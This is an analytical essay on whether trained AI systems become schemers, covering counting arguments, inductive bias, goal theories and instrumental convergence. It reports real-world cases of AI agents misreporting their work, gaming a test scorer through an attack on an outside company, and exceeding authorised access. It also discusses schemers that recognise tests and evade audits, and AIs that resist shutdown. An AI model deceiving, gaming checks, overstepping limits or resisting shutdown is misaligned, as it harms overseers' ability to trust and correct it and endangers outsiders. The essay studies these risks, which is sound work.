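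Belrose and Pope had said that the principle of indifference works for dice because we design dice to be fair. In response, Carlsmith also raised Yudkowsky's murder case. If one of a thousand people in a town is the murderer, most people would start by putting the chance that it's Mortimer Snodgrass near one in a thousand, although nobody designed the town to pick murderers fairly. Carlsmith thought Belrose and Pope still needed to explain cases like this.

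Good generalisation would be evidence against scheming if it showed that SGD prefers models with some property that schemers lack. Carlsmith asked what this property was. Consistent behaviour during and after training isn't enough, because a schemer pursues the same goal throughout and acts differently only when its opportunities change. Simplicity is a better candidate, since a preference for simple functions would explain why networks learn to add. But some people expect scheming because a schemer can have a very simple goal.

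Such a property would have to be strong evidence against scheming to explain the gap between the two estimates. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, so moving from the first to the second takes a likelihood ratio of 333. Some of the gap may come from a difference in conditions, because Carlsmith's figure is for highly capable models that already have goals. Explaining the rest would take evidence against scheming, which refuting a bad argument for it doesn't provide.

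Belrose and Pope briefly give some direct evidence. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to build. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior completely when it sees a subtle sign that it could escape. But a model that writes out its reasoning can carry out a long chain one step at a time, and any capable assistant has to react sharply to small differences in wording. The two points may justify a modest shift, but it's hard to see how they could justify a factor of hundreds.

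### Counting parameter settings instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objected that Belrose and Pope had counted every function once, even though SGD adjusts parameters and many different parameter settings can compute the same function. So the count has to be weighted by inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Hubinger said any formalism worth using must at least predict that networks generalise.

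A reader explained the point with computer files. Suppose a network can hold any program of up to one megabyte, about 8 million bits. A program that memorises its training data might need half of those bits for a table of answers, leaving 4 million that it never uses and that can take any value. A program that follows a simple rule might need only 8,000 bits, leaving 7,992,000 free. There are 2^4,000,000 files of the first kind and 2^7,992,000 of the second, so someone who counts files would expect the network to learn the rule.

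Experiments suggest that real networks work somewhat like this. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), Chris Mingard and colleagues considered the share of parameter settings that yields each function:

$$P(f) = \text{the probability that randomly chosen parameters compute } f$$

"Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost" estimates how likely a function would be if someone drew parameters at random and kept only the draws that fitted the training data, and compares this with how often SGD arrived at that function. The two agreed closely across several kinds of network and some small standard data sets. Although SGD does not draw parameters at random, on these tasks it usually ended up where such a draw would have. Drawing parameters at random is very different from drawing functions at random.

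The shares are extremely unequal, and simple functions have by far the largest. Mingard and colleagues examined this further in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), using small networks that answer yes or no. The number of functions with complexity $K$, measured in bits, grows roughly as $2^K$, while the share of parameter settings for each one falls at about the same rate:

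$$2^{K} \times 2^{-K} = 1$$

Complicated functions far outnumber simple ones, but the network's bias towards simple ones cancels that advantage. Training data with a simple pattern can then lead the network to learn a simple function. When the researchers changed the networks' starting parameters to weaken the bias, the networks generalised less well.

No bias could be good for every problem. Gyges mentions the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that all optimisation methods do equally well on average across every possible problem. Some methods work well in practice because the problems people care about have much in common.

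Hubinger was therefore right that a better count predicts generalisation, and the addition example doesn't refute a counting argument that uses such a count. But the argument now requires knowing what share of parameter settings gives a schemer. Alex Turner, who wrote a related critique in March 2024, thinks this is much harder to answer than how many functions there are, and says Hubinger agrees that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to answer it. Hubinger wrote that he has no airtight mathematical argument and now expects more from experiments than from theory.

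In an informal argument in a 2022 talk, Hubinger compared well-behaved models to three religious figures. Christ has God's values himself, Martin Luther looks them up in the Bible, and Pascal behaves well because he fears punishment, whatever else he cares about. Hubinger said there was essentially one Christ, several Luthers and a huge number of Pascals. But even a model with one set of values corresponds to a huge number of parameter settings, since you can reorder the neurons within a layer without changing what the network does. We therefore can't infer from the number of possible Pascals what share of the settings they take up.

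### How many bits it takes to scheme

We can still use a toy calculation to see what a weighted count would depend on. Suppose that a model has $2^{50}$ concepts, each of which could become its goal, and that it takes 50 bits to point to any one of them. One concept is the intended goal, and all the others would lead to scheming. Suppose also that a schemer needs $m$ extra bits of machinery, to work out that it should play along and to notice when it can stop. If each bit halves the share of parameter settings, the odds of a schemer against a model with the intended goal are about

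$$\frac{2^{50} \times 2^{-(50+m)}}{2^{-50}} = 2^{50-m}$$

With 30 bits of extra machinery, the odds are about a million to one in favour of scheming, and with 70 bits they are about a million to one against it. Nobody has measured $m$ or knows whether it means anything for a real network. The number of possible goals matters here, but a fairly small amount of extra machinery would cancel its effect.

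Carlsmith uses the same figure of $2^{50}$ concepts to argue that simpler goals give schemers little advantage, because they would save a model only 50 parameters out of a trillion. The extra reasoning that scheming requires could use a larger share of the model's resources. In what he also calls a toy calculation, if a model can take fewer than 10,000 steps in a row on each input and needs at least ten to conclude that it should do well in training, scheming uses about 0.1% of its thinking. Checking whether it is safe to escape might take much more reasoning, particularly if developers set traps that look like opportunities.

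Steven Byrnes countered that arguments about a powerful AI already assume that it can plan far ahead and could deceive people if it wanted to. In that case, training has already built most of the machinery for scheming, whether or not the AI schemes, and $m$ includes only the rest. He accepted that deception takes more computation than honesty, because a liar has to keep track of both the truth and the story, but he thought this might be very weak evidence.

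### Goals as descriptions of behaviour

Belrose and Pope offer a second argument to readers who would keep some form of indifference. They consider Huemer's rule that we should spread probability over whatever explains the rest, and deny that an AI's goals explain its behaviour. They call the opposite view goal realism. On this view, an AI has something like a slot for its goal, plus general machinery for achieving whatever goal the slot holds. If AIs were like that, it would make some sense to ask which of many goals had ended up in the slot.

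The alternative is goal reductionism, the view that a goal is a way of describing patterns in behaviour. Training gives a network many habits, each triggered by particular circumstances, and we say the network wants something if that sums up the habits well. Belrose and Pope think real networks will be more like this. A separate slot for the goal would be inefficient, because the rest of the network would have to keep information that was useless for the present goal in case another goal needed it. Training a whole network for its task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts.

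They add that even an explicit goal inside a system may not describe what the system does. Their example is a hospital program that uses a language model to generate many possible plans for an operation, scores each plan for the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the one with the lowest score. With an enormous number of plans to choose from, the program would find ones that happened to fool the scorer, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. It wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits.

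The example shows that a system can contain an objective without being a clever schemer, though the failure it describes would still be bad for the patient. The example also relies on a scorer that can't recognise an unusual plan as effective. Carlsmith replied that people do have explicit goals that explain what they do. Someone buys a plane ticket because she wants to go to New York and knows the flight will get her there. If future AIs plan as people do, it will be natural to explain their behaviour by their goals. One of the post's authors told a different commenter that they hadn't meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals.

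The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that natural selection couldn't distinguish frogs that aim at flies from frogs that aim at small black dots, as long as the dots around them were nearly always flies. He took this to be a problem for Darwin. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no further fact about what the frog is really aiming at. In their view, evolution and SGD only need to produce systems that behave properly in the situations they are likely to meet, and such systems are aimed at the right things in every way that matters.

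A reader answered that South Korea's fertility rate had fallen to 0.78 children per woman, even though natural selection had shaped humans to reproduce. Human habits served reproduction well enough in the conditions that produced them, but stopped doing so once people had contraception and other goals. So when we consider which situations an AI system is likely to meet, we have to include those that arise later, partly through its own success.

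Reductionism therefore doesn't remove the problem. If an AI's goal is just the pattern in its behaviour, that pattern includes what it would do in situations that nobody has tested, such as one where it could take control of its own training. Describing that behaviour without mentioning goals doesn't help us predict it. Reductionism does make one picture of scheming less plausible, in which an AI has a tidy hidden objective and waits for a chance to act on it. Belrose and Pope are right that people who argue by counting possible goals often assume this picture.

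Turner makes a similar complaint about the word "reward". Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that reinforcement learning (training by reward) typically creates a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal. Turner replies that reward in modern methods mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. A network that developers reward for finding coins need not have reward as its goal, or even represent it.

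He limited his criticism to the idea that scheming would appear by itself in a language model after pretraining and light further training from human feedback. He didn't claim that alignment was easy, and he excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. That exception covers much more now than it did in early 2024, because developers increasingly train models to complete long tasks on their own.

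### The coin at the end of the level

Readers of Belrose and Pope's post resumed the debate long afterwards, over a sentence from the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares write there that an AI would steer towards something other than what it was trained for because there are "many ways to perform well in training". One reader thought this argument proved too much, because image recognition, speech synthesis and chatbots also have many ways to perform well in training, and yet they work. A chatbot can follow instructions in other languages even when its instruction training was in English.

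The reader's main example came from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. But when they placed the coin randomly in only about 2% of training episodes, the agent learned to collect it.

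Both sides can use this example. When the training data didn't distinguish between the two goals, the agent learned the wrong one, though not an exotic one. A little data that did distinguish between them was enough to correct this. A vast number of other rules would also have fitted the new data, such as looking for the coin only in the training levels and doing something absurd everywhere else. The agent learned none of these, presumably because they are much more complicated than looking for the coin.

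Another commenter was not persuaded and argued that, on any reasonable guess about the bias of neural networks, the ways of fitting the training data that we wouldn't want vastly outweigh the ones we would. But the commenter had no measurement of that bias to support this, and the first reader had already asked why the same reasoning didn't rule out all the things that deep learning already does well.

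Byrnes gave the better answer. The game-playing agent couldn't have schemed, since it didn't know it was in training. For a capable AI that does know this, he argued, *every* goal is compatible with good performance, because the best way to serve any of them is to give the right answers until training ends. Moving the coin would not expose such an AI, because it would fetch the coin wherever the researchers put it. Byrnes agreed that if this kind of scheming isn't a realistic possibility for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom.

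In terms of Bayes' rule, the network's inductive bias sets the prior odds between two goals, and the AI's behaviour in training sets the likelihood ratio. The original levels gave a ratio of about 1 between "collect the coin" and "go right", so the bias determined which goal the network learned. Placing the coin at random made the ratio very large. If the other goal belongs to a competent schemer, the ratio stays near 1 however many levels the researchers add, so the bias again determines which goal is learned.

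### Generalising well and having the right goal

A trained system that generalises well will probably go on doing something sensible in cases that resemble its training, but how far this extends is uncertain. Belrose and Pope cite research by John Miller and colleagues as showing that performance in training predicts performance on tests that look quite different. A reader noticed that the research's main comparison seemed to be between tests that resemble the training data and tests that don't, rather than between training and testing.

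Belrose and Pope also exaggerate when they say that deep learning is strongly biased towards generalising "the way humans want". Another commenter observed that people have become good at guessing how networks will generalise. When a network does something they don't like, they work out what was missing from the data, collect more, and try again. The systems that reach the public are the ones for which this worked. So developers deserve part of the credit for how well these systems generalise, and they can only correct mistakes they notice.

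The bias itself may still favour the intended goal because of the order in which a model learns things, which a count of final models leaves out. A model can't scheme before it understands that it is in training. Carlsmith points out that until then it has to earn its reward honestly, which should push its goal close to the intended one. Further training can then correct small errors, for example by turning a desire for round gold things into a desire for gold coins, or by improving a slightly wrong idea of honesty. Real networks are also likely to consist of many interconnected habits, all directed at the task, and redirecting them all towards gaining power in the distant future would take much more work than changing a single stored goal.

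SGD also changes a model in small steps, each of which has to improve the score, and it's unclear that moving partway toward scheming would improve it. Carlsmith considers this a fairly strong objection to the idea that training would turn an honest model into a schemer as the easiest way to raise its score.

He doesn't consider the matter settled, because the number of scheming goals also matters here. If Bob has ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles, the nearest is probably Chinese, even though some of the Mexican ones are close. Similarly, with so many possible scheming goals, one may be close to the goal a model already has. A model that wants coins in the current episode, for example, may need only a small change to want coins forever. A model could also acquire an ambitious long-term goal early in training, by accident or because its developers wanted it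 to plan far ahead, and start scheming once it understood its situation.

For ordinary proxy goals, the evidence from generalisation is fairly encouraging. If developers can think of a situation where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour, and can include it in training, a few examples may be enough to remove the proxy. This evidence doesn't justify near-certainty of a bad outcome. The number of ways to do well in training can't justify the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however people train it.

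Evidence from generalisation is close to neutral on whether a model is scheming. A real chance to take power would separate a schemer from an honest model, but developers can't safely offer one, and a capable schemer would have reason to suspect a fake. Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that evidence about SGD's biases would interest him much more than the philosophical merits of counting arguments. So far, the best measurements of those biases come from small networks that were trained on simple tasks and couldn't have had hidden plans.

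## What the behaviour of trained models shows about their goals

Large language models are better subjects for this question than small networks because they can reason about their situation and could at least try to hide something. Since 2025, researchers and AI companies have published many findings about what these models do when someone retrains them, offers them choices or gives them a task they can't complete. A model's behaviour doesn't directly show its goals, but some findings are far more probable under one account of those goals than under another.

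Suppose a company trains a model to write software, intending it to do what users ask, stay within the permissions they give it and report honestly on its work. The model might end up with this intended goal, a proxy goal such as a high score from whatever program checks its work, or a goal unrelated to software, like making paperclips. A model that openly pursued an unrelated goal would score badly and training would change it, so a model that still has such a goal after training is probably a schemer.

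| Situation | Unrelated goal | Proxy goal | Intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work, similar to training | Works well | Works well | Works well |
| A task nobody can do honestly | Does whatever looks best to the developers | Cheats | Admits failure |
| A rule that stands in the way of a high score | Obeys if anyone might be watching | Breaks it | Obeys |
| A real chance to take power | Takes it | Takes it if that helps the score | Declines |

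Researchers can't tell which of these hypotheses is right by watching models do ordinary work, and they can't safely offer a model a real chance to take power. Most of the useful evidence comes from giving models impossible tasks or inconvenient rules, and from experiments that change a model slightly to see what else changes.

### Bad code and villains

The best-known experiment of that last kind is by Betley and colleagues, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes its design. Betley's group fine-tuned several well-behaved models, which means they trained them further on a small set of examples. In these examples, an assistant answered programming requests with code that contained security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct,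 an open coding model. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational.

The educational version's code was insecure too, so the security holes alone can't explain the hostility. The models presumably responded to what the examples implied about the writer, since someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program without mentioning them probably isn't a nice person.

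Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 unrelated prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed a wish to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the subtly wrong answers produced slightly more than the obviously wrong ones. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

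Wang and colleagues then examined GPT-4o's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into features that people can often interpret. They started with 2.1 million features, selected 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training, and strengthened each one. Ten features controlled the misbehaviour most strongly, and the strongest represented what the researchers called a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

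These characters seem to come from human writing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features. When they searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features, they found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that researchers can extract the persona structure from a model before any narrow training, which makes it more likely to be a cause than a feature found only after a model has started to misbehave.

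A schemer with an unrelated goal would probably not behave like this. It would write the insecure code that its trainers rewarded but stay polite everywhere else, since talk of robbing banks could lead them to correct it. The finding is much more probable if the model learned something like "answer as the character in these examples would", which is a proxy for good behaviour as long as the character is good. The finding is also compatible with a model that had the intended goal until the new training replaced it, though the small amount of training needed is evidence that the goal was not firmly fixed.

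The experiment also bears on how hard it is to specify a complicated goal. Wang and colleagues produced the same broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a single number for each answer. They infer that this kind of misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. If so, training can select a whole character that the model already represents instead of specifying it from scratch, and the hundred-bit penalty for complicated values overstates the difficulty. Training can also reverse the selection, since about 200 examples of secure code or other harmless material were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

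A pessimist would worry that training can select a character this easily by accident. Someone who trains a model on bad car advice doesn't intend to make it act like a criminal. However, most of the bad training data came from a language model that the researchers had told to be wrong. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become somewhat incoherent.

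### Choices between lives

Researchers can also ask a model what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave 23 models many pairs of these and made them choose one from each pair, presenting every pair in both orders. They then fitted a model in which each outcome $x$ has an average utility $m_x$ and varies randomly around it with variance $v_x$:

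$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. When this formula predicts choices the researchers left out of the fit, the preferences are coherent in the sense that one ranking underlies them.

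Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). Some of the preferences were strange. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country to the value GPT-4o put on different numbers of lives there, and calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more averse to gaining power by coercion, but also more opposed to future changes in their own values.

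No developer intended the exchange rate between American and Japanese lives, so if the measurement is sound, the rate is unlikely under the intended-goal hypothesis. A schemer would give the answers its developers wanted, which would value everyone equally. But the rate appears only when someone analyses many separate choices, and even a careful schemer might not notice that its choices implied one. The finding therefore counts against the intended goal more clearly than it counts for either rival.

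Larger models from different companies also had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. This is a better test between the two hypotheses, because we would expect preferences to converge if models pick up attitudes common in their shared training text, but would have little reason to expect it if training left them with arbitrary goals.

These conclusions depend on whether the method measures anything stable. The coherence persisted across translation into seven languages and changes in wording and capitalisation. However, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) criticises treating such preferences as fixed properties of a model, because they change with the context in which the model is deployed. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that superficial changes in the format of a survey often moved models' answers more than real cultural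 differences move people's. Averaging over both orders of the outcomes, as Mazeika and colleagues did, can also mislead, because a model that always picks option A is scored as indifferent between the two outcomes even though its answers don't depend on them.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats the remaining inconsistency as a sign that a model contains several rankings, rather than as noise. Together, these rankings predict the model's choices better than any single ranking does. People are inconsistent too, as *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) points out, so it is more useful to compare a model's inconsistency with people's than with perfect consistency.

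If a model has several preference rankings, all three hypotheses are incomplete, because each assumes that a model has one goal. A model may instead have a set of characters with different preferences and switch between them according to context, which fits the persona experiments well. This would make a single hidden purpose less likely, but a developer who had examined one character would still not have examined the others.

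### Good marks from a model that notices the test

AI companies now run large alignment tests before they release a model. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model has the best scores so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, and that it is much less likely than other recent models to exceed its permissions or take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but acknowledges that the testing still has limits.

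Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". It also reports tests of the model as an agent, without the released product's extra safeguards. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared, and it helped most often with legitimate security work. A model whose goal was simply to do what the user asked would behave this way, so the result is some evidence that Opus 5.5 learned a proxy for the intended goal. However, a model with the intended goal could also behave this way if it misjudged which requests were malicious.

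Outside confirmation is limited. Before the release of Opus 5.5, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tested whether the model could speed up AI research, but did not try to assess its alignment.

The good audit score is probable if Opus 5.5 has the intended goal, and also if it is a schemer that can recognise a test. The score is somewhat less probable if the model has a proxy goal, because the impossible tasks should expose some proxies. Suppose an honest model makes a serious mistake in one scenario out of 200. A schemer that recognises 95% of the tests, and misbehaves in a tenth of the rest, would fail at the same rate. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to look at the kinds of failures each model made.

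Anthropic measures how often its models recognise a test, and the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the figures. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores whether the model privately treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. The judge found this in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed what Mythos 5.2 did, so nobody outside the company can tell how much to discount the audit results.

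A model could behave worse when it thinks it is being tested, although people usually worry that it will behave better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. A model that believed what it was told could break into a real system while thinking that nothing was at stake. This is fairly probable whether the model's goal is the intended one, a proxy or something unrelated, so the incidents are weak evidence about which goal the models have. They are better evidence that it is risky to rely on a model's beliefs to keep it harmless.

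Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. But the incidents had made the company less certain, so its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

### Models that want to pass

The strongest evidence for proxy goals comes from OpenAI's models in the summer and autumn of 2026. In late September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking.

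Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get a model to both push through obstacles and stay within its limits. This is roughly what a proxy hypothesis predicts. If training rewards finishing the task more reliably than it rewards asking permission, a model that learns the goal of finishing tasks will treat a missing permission as another obstacle.

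A competent schemer would have been unlikely to fail these tests, because failing them prevented its release. The model is also unlikely, almost by definition, to have the intended goal, since it broke the company's intended limits. But the evidence is a company's summary of its own tests, and OpenAI hasn't established the cause. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will investigate, keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. This may well work if the problem is a proxy that training can expose, but it could teach a different proxy if the reward depends on whether the model *appears* to stay within its limits.

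In a more serious incident in July, about 700 of the AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scorer worked, with stealing the answers a lesser one. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their work.

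An agent whose goal was a passing score would have good reason to study the scorer, particularly if it had no honest way to pass. A reasonable guess at the probability of such behaviour might be 30% for agents with that goal, 1% for agents that cared about staying within their assignment, and perhaps 3% for a schemer with unrelated long-term plans. A schemer also wants good marks, but attacking an outside company is a very conspicuous way to get them. Even if each of these guesses is off by a factor of three, the incident favours the hypothesis that the agent was pursuing a proxy, in this case the passing score.

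This kind of evidence is biased towards clumsy misbehaviour, such as an obvious pursuit of test scores, because people only hear about what somebody notices. A model that schemed patiently would not cause an incident or an investigation. The incidents show that at least some models behave as though they have proxy goals, but they are weak evidence that no model has a better-hidden goal. In its analysis, METR also relied heavily on AI tools that it describes as often unreliable, because there were over a thousand very long transcripts.

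A more direct test would be to remove parts of the training data, retrain the models, and see whether their behaviour changes. According to The Decoder, METR says this would help, and that a thorough investigation would need access to the models and their training data. If the interest in scorers disappeared when developers left out the tasks that reward cheating, that would be much better evidence for the proxy hypothesis than anything the agents wrote.

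Wang and colleagues had earlier found a hint of the same pattern. Models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight, both of which are useful for cheating. They did not show the broadly malicious behaviour seen in models trained on bad advice.

### Recognisably human failures

Barnett and colleagues argued that the misbehaviour in the appendix to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was recognisably human. Later findings mostly support this view. Fine-tuned models act like villains in stories, and a reasoning model that OpenAI had rewarded for writing insecure code referred to its own "bad boy" persona. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models discount future rewards along much the same curve as people. Attention to how a task is graded can be human too, since some students who face an impossible exam look into how it is marked.

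But these traits fit together in a less human way. A mechanic who gives bad advice about brakes doesn't usually start recommending bank robbery, and nobody can make a criminal decent by showing him 200 examples of good code. Reordering the options on a questionnaire also doesn't change people's moral views much. The models' traits come from human writing, but whatever keeps a person's character stable over time seems weaker in them or works differently.

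If language models get their traits from human text, their goals must be far more likely to resemble human ones than any count of possible goals suggests. This supports the view that expecting alien goals is the special assumption. But human goals include those of tyrants and frauds, and training on bad car advice was enough to move a model towards them.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the human character is a role, and that whatever plays it may have different goals. The experiments on internal features are some evidence against this, because they show that human characters matter inside the network as well as in its output. But Wang and colleagues selected features by their effect on 44 prompts about money, power, health and similar subjects, so they would have missed any goal that none of those prompts triggered.

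The balance may also change as training changes. Learning from human text explains the villains better than it explains the agents at Hugging Face, whose interest in the scorer looks more like a result of training on reward. Byrnes expects later AI to learn mostly from reward. If he is right, the human-like behaviour in these findings will be a poorer guide to later systems.

### What present models cannot show about a superintelligence

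Part of the case that present models are safe depends on their weakness. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. That is a good reason for confidence in those models, but it won't apply to a superintelligence. The company also acknowledges limitations, including that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

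Running many tests doesn't remove this problem. If an audit of 10,000 scenarios found no dangerous act, we could be 95% confident that the true rate in scenarios of that kind was below about 0.03%. A system that made a million such decisions daily could still act dangerously up to about 300 times a day. The bound also doesn't cover situations unlike those in the audit, and a superintelligence would create many of those itself.

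The findings about proxies are hard to extrapolate for a related reason. A weak model that is aiming for a passing score and can't earn one can do little harm beyond faking an answer. The agents in July apparently had much the same goal, but they were skilled enough to break into another company's systems. The damage grew with their abilities even if the goal stayed the same, and no experiment on present models can establish whether a superintelligence with such a goal would stop once it controlled the scorer.

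## Whether values unlike ours would lead to catastrophe

An AI that cares only about getting a passing score doesn't share human values, but that alone doesn't make it dangerous. People sometimes defend the claim that an AI will kill or disempower us with arguments that support only the claim that its values won't match ours. A match is a narrow possibility, but killing or disempowering us is only one of the many things that could follow a mismatch.

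### Half of an antiprediction

It is easy to make the same slip with Yudkowsky's example about the speed of AI progress. When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, reopened the essay for discussion, a reader called DanielLC questioned whether "less than a week" was an antiprediction (a claim that only denies a narrow possibility). He wrote that the antiprediction would be that an AI takes less than a week *or more than a century* to pass from below human ability to above it. Predicting less than a week requires some further evidence.

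The original essay stated both halves. *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* then sets the slow half aside because a faster AI would overtake a slow one. That may be true, but it's a claim about competition between AIs and assumes somebody builds a fast one. The scale of possible times doesn't settle the question either. Most of Yudkowsky's scale lies below a week only because it starts at the Planck time. If it started at one second, 33% would lie below a week and 46% above a century.

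In the 2010 exchange over Goertzel's essay, a reader made a similar correction to a commenter who had called human values the privileged hypothesis. The reader replied that Goertzel had defined the Scary Idea as an involuntary end to the human race, which could be very different from a failure to optimise for our specific values. The reader argued that humanity isn't so fragile that it can survive only under a superintelligence that shares its values. The commenter agreed that Goertzel hadn't used the term to mean a failure to optimise for human values, but said that was the aspect they had been discussing.

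An AI in that middle ground might follow instructions without caring about anyone, or leave for another star system. Anyone who expects it to kill people instead needs to explain why.

### Staying switched on

The usual argument that values unlike ours would lead to catastrophe relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give an agent the same reasons to survive and to gain resources and power. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) developed the idea. A machine built to make paperclips can't make them if it is destroyed, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't fear death. It also has reasons to protect its goals from tampering and to acquire better technology and more raw materials.

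*Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AIs with different goals to drivers with different destinations, nearly all of whom need to stop for fuel. On this view, a superintelligence would be indifferent to people and would endanger them because they are in its way or made of useful material.

A small example shows where the convergence comes from. Suppose an AI can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the AI's favourite, then

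$$P(\text{staying on is best}) = \frac{3}{4}$$

If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of three, and being switched off led to one, the probability that the AI would prefer to stay on would be 99%. We can estimate this without knowing what the AI wants, because switching it off rules out nearly everything it might want.

The result assumes that each outcome is equally likely to be the AI's favourite, which training could change. If developers made "off when asked" ten times as likely to be the favourite as each of the other three, the chance that staying on is best would be only 3 in 13, or 23%. The example also includes no people except whoever holds the switch. An AI that stays on has disobeyed one instruction, but it would need a further reason to harm anyone.

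### What a majority of reward functions means

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general version of this result. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which gives some reward, and follows the best possible strategy for its reward function. They define the power of a state $s$ as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions $R$:

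$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent can expect from $s$ onwards, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how much it cares about the future. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't affect that reward. If rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in either of two places has a power of 2/3, because that is the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

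Turner and colleagues define what "most" reward functions favour by taking any reward function and listing every way of assigning its rewards to different states. If the four outcomes in the off-switch example have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six, so staying on is best in the other 18. Their theorem is that, if the environment has certain symmetries, the choice with more options is best in at least as many assignments as the choice with fewer, whatever reward function you start with.

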